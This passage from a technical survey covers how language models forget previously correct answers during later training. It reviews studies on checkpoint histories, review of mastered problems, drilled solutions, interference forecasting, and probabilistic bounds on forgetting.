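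### Questions a language model solved along the way

Developers who have saved checkpoints can put any question to each of them and reconstruct a history afterwards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, did this for reasoning problems. They define three scores, all as shares of the questions in a benchmark:

- The Lost Score is the negative flip rate over all items, from the base model to the fine-tuned one.
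- The Ever Correct Score counts questions that at least one saved checkpoint gets right.
- The Temporal Forgetting Score counts questions that some checkpoint gets right and the final one gets wrong. It equals the Ever Correct Score minus the final accuracy.

For 13 publicly available models, the Lost Score averaged between 6.1% and 16.0% over three benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised OpenR1-7B's score on OlympiadBench from 42.5% to 56.6%, but the model could no longer solve problems making up 9.2% of the benchmark, more than a fifth of those its base model had solved.

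To track answers during training, Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 math problems. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or fine-tuning on worked solutions. They saved eight checkpoints per run and took one greedy answer to each question. The table gives the ranges over the six runs.

| Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some checkpoint | Solved and then lost |
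|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 11.0–43.9% | 26.0–62.9% | 15.0–19.0% |
| MATH-500 | 36.2–79.8% | 66.0–90.4% | 6.4–29.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13.1–33.8% | 65.1–81.4% | 38.9–56.1% |

The full range, 6.4% to 56.1%, is measured as a share of all questions, not of final errors as the paper's abstract says. As a share of final errors, the range is 17% to 75%.

The highest values are weak evidence of forgetting. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, and a model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions and right at the end on 25%. Its Temporal Forgetting Score would be 65%, higher than any that Li and colleagues measured. Guessing matters much less on the two math tests, but noise can still make a solution look forgotten. The score also rises with the number of checkpoints, since each one is another chance to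 be right.

A second experiment gives better evidence that some solutions became rarer. Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2024 competition problem from the final Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint, and compared them with 64 answers spread over all eight checkpoints. Spreading the answers solved over 19 percentage points more of the problems at least once. It would have made no difference if every checkpoint had the same chance of solving a given problem. Taking the most common of the 64 answers was also more accurate across checkpoints, at over 21% compared with 13% for the final checkpoint alone.

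These checkpoints could provide warnings, since an answer that appeared and disappeared during one round of fine-tuning may be at risk in the next. Li and colleagues used them to recover lost solutions but did not test this prediction.

### Reviewing mastered problems

Reinforcement learning can produce a history of results on each problem without extra sampling, because the model already attempts each problem several times. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a problem mastered when the model gets every attempt right, by default eight out of eight. They describe training as a turnover in which some problems join the mastered set while others leave it.

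The common training method GRPO doesn't protect problems the model has already mastered. It compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the same problem. If six of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.75, so the correct attempts score 0.25 above it and the wrong ones 0.75 below, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, and training does nothing to counteract their effect on the mastered problem until the model starts to fail it.

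Qin and colleagues reviewed mastered problems while training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on questions about images. Of 1,275 reviews, 269 (21%) produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the other 1,006 produced only right answers.

The 21% is weak evidence of forgetting by itself, because problems with a constant pass probability of 0.97 would fail at least once in 22% of reviews. Problems that failed a review also came back for another, so unstable ones appear more often among the 1,275. Qin and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison, in which they started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay. The delayed group did worse at the time of its review, and the gap grew as the delay increased from 5 training steps to 40.

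Their method, ReMind, does this routinely. Each newly mastered problem has a 25% chance of joining a queue. Every fifth training step, problems from the front of the queue replace up to a tenth of the batch, and the model attempts them again. If all the attempts at a problem succeed, it leaves the queue. Otherwise its results are now mixed, so it contributes to the update and goes to the back of the queue. Reviews make up about 2% of the problems in training.

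| Training method | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| With review of random mastered problems | 62.40 |
| With review of random problems seen before | 62.92 |
| With ReMind | 64.06 |

ReMind raised the average by 3.81 points, and three more runs with other seeds gave almost the same score. But reviewing any earlier problems produced 2.67 of those points, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing which problems the model had mastered or forgotten.

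ReMind also reduced forgetting. Near the end of training, the model failed about 155 validation problems that it had once solved, compared with about 190 under GRPO. The total number of problems it had ever solved was similar under both methods.

Passing a review did not guarantee that the model would keep solving a problem. At a later checkpoint, the model failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5% of the problems that had left the queue by step 200, compared with 15.3% of the same problems under GRPO. The comparison favors ReMind because it uses problems that the model got right in ReMind's own run. Because a single failure counts, a uniform pass probability of just over 99% would produce the 11.5% figure, and one of just under 99% would produce 15.3%. The audit therefore can't show whether the model got slightly worse on many problems or much worse on a few.

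Review helped here, although showing fragile images more often had not helped in Daga and Ramu's experiments. One likely reason is that their images stayed in the training set, and the networks usually relearned a forgotten image within a pass or two. In a single pass of reinforcement learning, the model doesn't see a mastered problem again unless someone reintroduces it.

### Repeated solutions

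Some recipes for training reasoning models use a thousand worked solutions or fewer and repeat them many times. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested how this repetition affects a model's later durability.

All the models started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base and received 140 training updates on correct solutions that the base model had written. The drilled model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. The once-trained model trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. A fresh-solution model trained on the drilled model's problems just as often, but with a new solution nearly every time.

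Sheikh then trained each model on material that does not teach mathematics. The mild stage was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions at the original learning rate. The two harsh stages each had 20 updates at three times that rate, one using instructions and the other using puzzles with bare answers. The table gives accuracy on 221 competition problems from MATH-500. Every model had to reason before answering.

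| Model | Before the later stage | After mild instructions | After harsh instructions | After bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Before the later stage, the drilled model had slightly higher accuracy than the other three, so nobody could have used accuracy to predict the damage. The fresh-solution model shows that the repeated texts, not the small number of problems, caused it.

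The same thing happened with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on 59 harder problems from the AIME competitions of 2025 and 2026. After the harsh instruction stage, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 2.5% for the drilled model and from 74.6% to 64.4% for the once-trained one. These figures are imprecise because there are so few problems, but the gap is very large. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much of it they lose in later training.

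The direction of the effect was consistent, but its size varied. Under the harsh instruction stage, the drilled 9-billion-parameter model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained model, depending on which set of solutions it was drilled on.

Confidence would probably have been misleading too. Sheikh measured how far training had moved each model from the base model's own solutions, using the average drop in log-probability per token:

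$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

For the drilled model, $B$ was 0.111, which makes each token about 10% less likely on average. For the once-trained and fresh-solution models, it was close to zero. Most of the drilled model's $B$ came from places where its top token was the same as the base model's but had an even higher probability. The repetition that raised these probabilities also made the skill as a whole less durable.

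$B$ is available before the later stage and identified every fully drilled model, but it did not predict how much accuracy a model would lose. Sheikh trained another model once on solutions sampled at a low temperature, which made it more confident without repeating any text. Its $B$ was three-quarters of the drilled model's, but its accuracy was almost unchanged after both harsh stages. A Nemotron model that had seen its solutions only about three times had a far smaller $B$ and still lost 25.8 points in the harsh instruction stage, about 14 more than its once-trained counterpart.

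The lost reasoning was easy to restore. After the harsh instruction stage, five updates on 160 new worked solutions closed 98% of the gap between the drilled model and the once-trained one. Twenty updates on reasoned replies to ordinary chat questions, with almost no mathematics, did the same. The later training had suppressed the behavior without erasing it, as with the refusals that ten examples restored, but someone who fine-tunes the model and stops there still gets wrong answers.

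Developers can also prevent most of the damage. In a mild instruction stage of 60 updates, making the drilled model's own solutions 6.25% of the training data cut its extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. Sheikh did not test this in the harsh stages.

These results seem to conflict with those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that teaching a fact through varied examples did not help a model retain it. This may be because their facts were new to the model, whereas Qwen3.5 could already solve the math problems. Sheikh also taught the model something it could hardly do, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. The drilled model reached only 37.9%, compared with 66.3% for the once-trained model. The model trained on fresh solutions later lost the largest share of what it had learned.

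## How the new training data determines what is forgotten

How easily a correct answer is lost depends on the update as well as on the answer. In Sheikh's harsh stages, the drilled model lost about twice as much accuracy when retrained on puzzles with bare answers as when retrained on everyday instructions. The learning rate and the number of updates were the same, so the difference came from the new material. Developers usually know that material before they retrain, so they can try to predict which old answers it puts at risk.

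### Interference between two examples

Training on one example can change the answer to another because both answers depend on the same weights. This effect is called interference. For a small training step, calculus gives its approximate size. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the new example, the negative log-probability of the desired output. Its gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is a list of numbers, one per weight, for how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, so the margin of an old answer changes by about

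$$\Delta m_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla m_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the old margin is (1, 2), the gradient of the new loss is (3, −1), and the learning rate is 0.1. The inner product is 3 − 2 = 1, so the old margin falls by 0.1. If the new gradient is (3, −2), the inner product is −1 and the margin rises by 0.1. If it is (−2, 1), the inner product is zero and the margin does not change.

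Over a whole training run, these changes add up to the average shift $\mu_i$ in the general flip formula. The approximation gets worse as the weights move, because the gradients change with them. Su and Zhang study when the approximation can still bound the forgetting of an individual fact. It also takes a lot of computation, since each gradient has billions of entries for a model with billions of weights.

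### The side effects of one correction

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, looked for a way to predict forgetting with less computation. They used three language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters and collected questions each model got wrong. They corrected one mistake at a time with brief training, then retested the model on old examples from 36 tasks. A correction typically made the model forget between 1% and 10% of those examples.

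The connection between the corrected example and the forgotten one is often hard to see. In one case, FLAN-T5 had correctly judged that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were duplicates. After a correction to a question about research methods in public relations, it answered "not duplicates". The table shows the scores of the two competing first words of the answer.

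| Word | Change on the corrected question | Old question, before | Old question, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "duplicates" | −3.78 | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "not" | −3.38 | −2.30 | −2.56 |

Neither word had a real chance of being the answer to a question about research methods, so the changes in the second column did no harm there. But they partly carried over to the old question, where "duplicates" lost 0.14 more than "not". Its margin over "not" had been only 0.07, so it fell to −0.07.

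Jin and Ren's first forecaster tries to predict this transfer. If $\Delta z$ is the change in an example's scores, the first-order approximation gives

$$\Delta z_{\text{old}} \approx \Theta(\text{old},\text{new})\,\Theta(\text{new},\text{new})^{-1}\,\Delta z_{\text{new}}$$

where $\Theta$ contains the inner products of the gradients of the two examples' scores. With a single score per example, an inner product of 2 between the examples and of 20 between the new example and itself would mean that a tenth of the change carries over. The forecaster adds the predicted change to the old scores and checks whether another word comes out on top. To save computation, one version replaces the gradients with the model's own final-layer representations, which is correct to first order if training changes only the last layer. Another version learns the representations from earlier corrections.

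The second forecaster skips the scores. It learns a vector $h$ for every example and estimates the probability of forgetting directly:

$$P(\text{forget}) = \sigma\left(h_{\text{old}}\cdot h_{\text{new}} + b_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $b_{\text{old}}$ reflects how often earlier corrections made the model forget the old example. A simple baseline ignores the new example and predicts forgetting for every old example that earlier corrections made the model forget more than a set number of times.

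Jin and Ren scored the forecasts with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted losses that occur) with recall (the share of actual losses that the forecast includes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a forecaster lists 100 examples and the model forgets 50 of those and 75 others, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. The table gives the F1 scores in percent.

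| Forecaster | BART0, last layer trained | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 780M, last layer | FLAN-T5 780M, all weights | FLAN-T5 3B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
| Score changes, model's own representations | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| Score changes, learned representations | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 31.4 |
| Direct prediction | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 43.0 |

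The version that uses the model's own representations works well when training changes only the last layer, where the theory behind it applies, and badly otherwise. Direct prediction is the best or close to the best in every column, but on FLAN-T5 with more than the last layer trained, it beats the frequency baseline by only about 2 to 5 points. These forecasters are largely predicting which old examples break under almost any correction. The old margin might explain part of that pattern, but the comparison didn't include it by itself.

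The forecaster also transferred poorly to new kinds of tasks when it relied only on what it had learned about pairs of examples. On BART0, direct prediction without the frequency term scored 74.2 on corrections from familiar tasks and 34.9 on those from unfamiliar ones. Adding the frequency term raised the score on unfamiliar tasks to 50.1, compared with 46.2 for frequency alone. When Jin and Ren corrected many mistakes in a row, precision stayed fairly stable, but recall fell because the forecaster had been trained on the original model and failed to predict more and more of the examples that the updated model forgot.

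Developers can reduce forgetting through replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, and even an imperfect forecast can help them choose which examples to use. After a series of corrections, BART0 lost 9.3% of its accuracy on old examples without replay and 5.8% with replay of random examples. Choosing the examples by frequency reduced the loss to 4.6%, and choosing them by direct prediction reduced it to 1.6%. Replaying the examples that the model actually forgot reduced it to 0.9%, but this requires testing every old example after each correction.

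### A table of tasks and old examples

Most updates teach a whole task, not one answer. For these updates, Jin and Ren stopped trying to work out interference from the examples' content and used past losses instead (*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, 2025). They fine-tuned separate copies of a model on different tasks and recorded how much each copy's loss rose on each old example. This gave a matrix with a row for every new task and a column for every old example. For the language model OLMo-7B, the matrix had 85 rows and 141,876 columns.

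An invented matrix shows how someone could predict the missing entries. The numbers are increases in loss, in hundredths.

| New task | Recipe | News story | Forum post | Computer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Translating | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Answering trivia | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.5 | 3 | ? | ? |

Every complete row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has a rank of one. Some tasks cause more forgetting than others, but all of them damage the old examples in the same order. The two known entries for paraphrasing are 1.5 times those for summarizing, so the missing ones should be 4.5 and 6. If the loss on the program actually rises by 10, the matrix needs a second pattern for tasks that are especially hard on code. In general, a matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such patterns:

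$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the damage that task $i$ does to example $j$, $\alpha_{ik}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the task, and $\beta_{jk}$ is the example's sensitivity to it.

For the OLMo models, one pattern explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and three explained at least 69%. So a model tends to forget the same old examples whatever it learns next, but a substantial part of the forgetting depends on the new task. For example, OLMo-7B forgot less of the pages from the programming site Stack Overflow when it learned summarizing, and more when it learned certain kinds of paraphrasing. Three patterns explained over 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for the newer OLMo 2. If that trend continues, a fixed list of easily forgotten examples will be less useful for current models.

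To predict the damage from a new task, Jin and Ren measured it on 30 randomly chosen old examples and estimated it for the rest. When predicting right-to-wrong flips, this method had an F1 of 58.2% for familiar kinds of tasks, compared with 6.4% for random guessing. A simpler formula that adds one number for the task and one for the example reached 55.8%, so here too, most of the score didn't require knowing which tasks damage which examples. For unfamiliar kinds of tasks, all the methods scored between 42.9% and 44.1%.

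The 30 measurements require a model that has already trained on the new task for at least a few steps, so developers can't make the forecast before any retraining, but they can make it from a trial run or the first tenth of the real one. They can then replay the old examples with the highest predicted losses more often. In most tests, this reduced forgetting of other old examples more than random replay did, and the difference was statistically significant. It did not significantly improve scores on general benchmarks.

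Developers retraining someone else's model may not have its original training data to replay. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), text that the model generates can replace that data without loss of performance.

### When similarity fails to predict forgetting

In the OLMo-1B matrix, gradient similarity hardly indicated which examples interfere, although the first-order formula suggests it should. Forgetting had a correlation of only 0.06 with gradient similarity, 0.02 with the similarity of the texts' representations, and −0.05 with a measure of shared words.

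*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a much stronger connection. Language models were trained on questions they had gotten wrong, then retested on questions they had gotten right. Among the previously correct questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the strongest opposition and was much rarer in the third with the weakest.

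The two results are compatible. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* compares two extremes within sets of similar questions, while Jin and Ren's correlation covers every combination of 85 varied tasks and many thousands of documents. Gradients at the start of training also describe only the first small step of a long run. They may help rank closely related questions but be of little use for a mixed collection.

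### Overlap between old and new facts

Kaplan and colleagues offer an explanation of interference between facts, based on a simple model of memory. The model represents each subject, such as Milan, by a list of numbers $k$ called its key, and each answer, such as Italy, by another list $u$. It stores all its facts in one matrix:

$$W = \sum_x u_{\text{answer}(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

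The second formula gives the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$. Because the keys of different cities are similar, every stored city affects Milan's scores a little. Training on a new fact, such as that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, changes the score of answer $y$ for Milan by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\,\rho$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the answers the model currently expects for Bergadena, weighted by their probabilities, and $\rho$ is the inner product of the keys of Bergadena and Milan. If the keys have nothing in common, $\rho$ is zero and Milan is safe. If they overlap, Milan's score for Greece rises in proportion. With $\delta$ now standing for the total change from all the new facts, the answer flips when

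$$\delta_{\text{Greece}} - \delta_{\text{Italy}} > m$$

where $m$ is Milan's margin before fine-tuning.

With many new facts, some of the changes cancel. What remains has a spread that grows with the accumulated overlap $S=\sum_j\rho_j^2$, the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects. The chance of forgetting is then roughly

$$P(\text{forget}) \approx g\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

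where $g$ is a decreasing function and $d$ is the length of the keys. This is the thin-margin formula with a spread that depends on the new data. Four times as many new facts with the same overlap double the spread, so an answer would need twice the margin to be equally safe.

To test the role of overlap, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After it learned a million of them, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points with the recombined names, but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. Using real countries, invented ones or random codes as the answers made little difference to forgetting.

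They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the recombined names with pieces of identifiers. The table gives the similarity of each kind to real cities in the original model and the accuracy lost after training on 10,000 facts.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
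| Recombined, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence that overlap matters, because the questions, the answers and the number of facts stayed the same. A developer could also measure overlap before retraining. The result is weaker evidence for the formula. If we use the similarities in the table as $\rho$, the accumulated overlap is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 recombined names. By the formula, the identifiers should do more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the recombined names. Some of the measured similarity may be common to all names and do no harm.

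Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a guide to which facts are more at risk, not how large the risk is. Its derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of those answers belongs to a tested fact, but neither assumption held in the experiments. The experiments varied the overlap and the number of facts but not the margin, so they did not test the formula's prediction that a wide margin protects an answer.

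The same data can cause much less forgetting with a different training method. In their main experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot. Final accuracy on old facts was 91% with the penalty and 78% without it, while the share of new facts learned fell only from 95% to 93%. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. A forecast based only on the new data therefore has to assume a particular training method.

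### Facts that the update includes

The simplest thing to check about an update is whether its training data includes the fact at risk. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's gene-ontology study, the training set included 22 of the 43 terms whose identifiers Llama 3.1 8B already gave correctly.

The included terms had a hazard ratio of 0.10, so at any given point they were about 90% less likely than the omitted terms to be lost for the first time. The difference in total losses is smaller because the risk to the omitted terms builds up over 20 passes. For example, if 90% of the omitted terms were lost at some point, a hazard ratio of 0.10 would imply that about 21% of the included terms were lost.

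Like latent knowledge (the score from repeated sampling), a term's popularity did not predict losses reliably.

| Predictor | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 0.10 | 0.03–0.32 |
| Latent knowledge | 0.86 | 0.16–4.65 |
| Frequency of the identifier in medical articles | 0.33 | 0.10–1.16 |
| Frequency of the term in medical articles | 1.04 | 0.60–1.80 |
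| Number of gene and protein annotations | 0.62 | 0.27–1.42 |

With only 24 losses among the 43 terms, the study could detect only very large effects. The result for identifier frequency is compatible with anything from a tenfold reduction in risk to a slight increase. The protective effect of training is clear even in this small sample, but it is the least surprising result, since the model was being trained on exactly those answers.

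A much larger sample suggests that the strength of the old knowledge does matter. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, only some of the 50,000 examples were familiar to OLMo 2 7B from its original training. Among examples with the same loss just before the chemistry fine-tuning, the probability of the familiar ones fell about a quarter as much as that of the unfamiliar ones. The model's confidence before fine-tuning therefore didn't fully predict how well it would retain an example. However, the study measured changes in probability and didn't count how many answers flipped.

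### Lost or hidden

A model can answer a question wrongly after retraining even though it still has the knowledge needed to answer it correctly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for this. In one experiment, accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Brief training on half of the old facts then restored answers about the other half, which would be impossible if the model had erased those facts.

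A model can even recover forgotten answers without training on any of the old data again. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* trained a small language model on biographies of invented people until it recalled every fact. The people were split into two groups, and each group's hometowns, employers and other details came from a separate list. The model then learned about new people whose details all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group fell to 53% by step 30, returned to 93%, and later declined to 75%, so the share of old answers counted as flipped depends on when recall is measured.

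The paper attributes the collapse to an effect shared by all the new facts. Early in training, the model improves fastest on the new people by favoring answers from the second list in general. Questions about old people resemble questions about new ones, so the model favors the second list there too, and its answers outrank those from the first list. In a second version of the model, without some of the usual layers, recall at the lowest point was 12%, but for 86% of the old facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers on its own list.

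Recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the model rescales its internal state to a fixed length. A large shared push takes up most of that length and leaves less for what is specific to each person. This does no harm until the model has learned individual details about the new people. The push then interferes with those details, and further training reduces it for old and new people alike. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow final decline. When the new details came from both lists, there was no strong shared push, and recall declined slowly from the start.

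The pattern partly carried over to OLMo 2 1B, which learned either about invented people or about the manufacturers of real products. The table shows its recall of old facts.

| Time of check | After learning about invented people | After learning about real products |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87% | 87% |
| Steps 25–30 | about 93% | about 93% |
| Step 80 | 28% | 73% |
| Step 400 | 38% | 55% |

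At step 80, at least 68% of the originally correct answers had flipped with the invented people and at least 16% with the real products, so the invented people looked about four times as harmful. By step 400, the figures were 56% and 37%. The paper suggests that recall did not recover with the real products because their names give clues to the manufacturer, so the shared push remained useful. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the experiment covered only one pretrained model.

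In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated hidden from lost knowledge in a different way. They trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the other rules. But when such a sequence appeared in the input, they could still use it to predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

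The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The time until the behavior disappeared was proportional to $1/\eta$, while the time until the internal representations deteriorated was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. We would expect this if a steady push causes the first change and accumulated random noise causes the second. After $t$ steps, a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to $\eta t$, but random steps partly cancel and move it only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$.

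A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone behaved in much the same way. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representation of French text deteriorated only after about step 100. The model recovered its French immediately if Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data before that point, but relearned it much less easily afterward. In two Qwen models for writing code, this delay between the behavior stopping and the representation deteriorating appeared only in some cases. All of these updates narrowed the training data, so the results may not apply to updates that teach new facts.

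Whether an item counts as a negative flip can therefore depend on when someone checks it. For users, the relevant version is the one they receive, because its output is wrong even if the model still stores the correct answer. When testing a predictor, a single check can mix two kinds of loss. A push that affects all old answers alike should flip those with small margins over the newly favored answers, while slow erosion should depend more on how much each fact overlaps with the new data. A signal could then predict flips well at step 80 and poorly at step 400 of the same run. None of these studies tested that, but developers who save checkpoints could by scoring the same forecast at each one.

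## Bounding the chance of forgetting before training starts

A forecast like Jin and Ren's ranks old examples by risk, which helps developers choose what to replay. But developers can't tell from the ranking whether the fact at the top has a 1% or a 30% chance of being lost. The bell-curve formula for margins gives only a rough probability. Su and Zhang instead use measurements taken before the run to calculate an upper limit on each fact's chance of being lost, such as "at most 1%".

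### Measuring how margins respond

In Su and Zhang's main experiments, a language model first learns 320 associations between invented names and four possible labels. Su and Zhang choose 64 of these as protected facts, then train the model on 128 new associations. In another version, the protected facts are true facts the model already knew, and the new material is false statements about other subjects. The models have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters.

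The second stage trains only a LoRA adapter. It uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient at each step, and it clips any gradient whose norm exceeds 1. Most runs last 40 steps, with a check every ten steps. A fact counts as forgotten if its margin is below zero at any check, even if it recovers later.

The method begins with a reference run, one ordinary run of the second stage with a fixed order of examples. The method covers only eligible facts, which the model gets right at every check in this run. About 65% of the protected facts are eligible, according to the published counts.

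Next come the probes. Su and Zhang push the weights slightly in one direction at some step of the reference run, replay the rest with the same examples, and record the margins. They then do the same with a push in the opposite direction. If each push has size $\epsilon$ and the resulting margins are $Y^+$ and $Y^-$, the fact's response to that direction is

$$q = \frac{Y^+ - Y^-}{2\epsilon}$$

The two pushes are each of size 0.02, in opposite directions. If a margin is 1.01 after one push and 0.99 after the other, the response is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, so a push of 0.1 should raise the margin by 0.05.

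They repeat this at several steps for the eight directions that most affect the margins of a sample of protected facts. The responses form a first-order model, which assumes that doubling a push doubles its effect and that the effects of separate pushes add up. In 15 tests on six models, the changes in margin it predicted for new combinations of small pushes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured changes.

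### Why the forecasts failed

Su and Zhang registered five forecasts based on this model before testing them on new data, and all five missed their targets. The closest gave each fact a probability of being forgotten, assuming bell-curve noise. Its average error was 6 percentage points, above the limit of 5, and every error was a false alarm. Another forecast was that changing the direction of some added noise would shift the forgetting rate by 14.5 points, but the measured difference was 3.2. A score meant to identify the facts with the worst predictions had a rank correlation with the errors of 0.64 at first, but 0.08 on new facts.

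The fourth failed forecast was that copies of a model with the same margins on the protected facts would behave alike in later training, however they had reached those margins. They did not, so margins leave out something that affects later changes, which matters for any forecast based on them. The fifth forecast, of how far such copies would drift apart, got the direction wrong.

A theorem in the same paper explains how a model can be accurate for small changes and still fail over a whole run. Suppose its error at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$ as long as the weights stay in the region where someone has checked it. Its forecast of any event is then wrong by at most

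$$P(\text{the run leaves the region}) + \sum_t \varepsilon_t$$

If the error is 0.001 at each of 40 steps and the run has a 10% chance of leaving the region, the forecast is within 14 percentage points of the truth. If the run is certain to leave, this limit on the forecast's error is useless. More measurements inside the region can't fix this, because two training processes can be identical there and completely different outside it.

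Training runs of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, go beyond the range in which Su and Zhang checked the first-order model, which was weight changes of up to 0.08. Random variation alone moves the weights by about 0.77 in 40 steps, and forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, or 18 times the largest change they checked.

Part of the problem is curvature, which makes the gradients change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that fine-tuning can at first avoid the directions that matter for a model's safety behavior and later move along them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. If it grows at exactly that rate, doubling the length of a short run multiplies the damage by 16, and measurements of the first few steps would show almost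 none of it.

Small differences between runs can also grow. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that changing a single weight at the start of training from scratch can lead two otherwise identical image classifiers to different solutions. Fine-tuning was generally more stable, but this depended on the task, and longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

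*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between short and long runs when predicting the effect of removing training examples. For a small language model, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with actual retraining over 25 steps, but only 0.17 to 0.22 over the full 30,518 steps. Rankings of the examples computed with one seed were also almost useless for another.

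First-order predictions can work over a whole training run in easier conditions. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter language model. The experiments kept the starting weights and data order fixed, and used training procedures whose results change smoothly with the data. A bound on forgetting must also hold for runs with a new data order.

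### A random walk toward zero

Su and Zhang therefore ask only how likely a margin is to reach zero, without trying to predict its whole path. A new run uses the same examples in a different order, so each margin deviates from its path in the reference run in random steps. They treat the sum of these steps as a martingale, a process in which the next step is zero on average (Tropp, 2011, *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*).

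Such a process is unlikely to go far because most of its steps cancel. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 40 steps is +0.05 or −0.05. The total ends at −1 or lower only if at least 30 steps go down, which has a probability of about 0.11%. Including walks that reach −1 but end above it raises this only to about 0.15%.

The bound for a fact uses four numbers:

- $a$ is the distance to the boundary, or the fact's lowest margin in the reference run minus 0.01.
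- $V$ is the variance of the total random movement. The probes provide an estimate, which Su and Zhang double for safety.
- $c$ is the largest possible single step. It is limited because the gradients have a maximum length.
- $R$ is the coefficient change. A push at step 10 might lower the margin by 0.3 at step 20 but by only 0.1 at step 40. The calculation uses the effects at the end of the run, and $R$ is the most this can distort the margin at any check.

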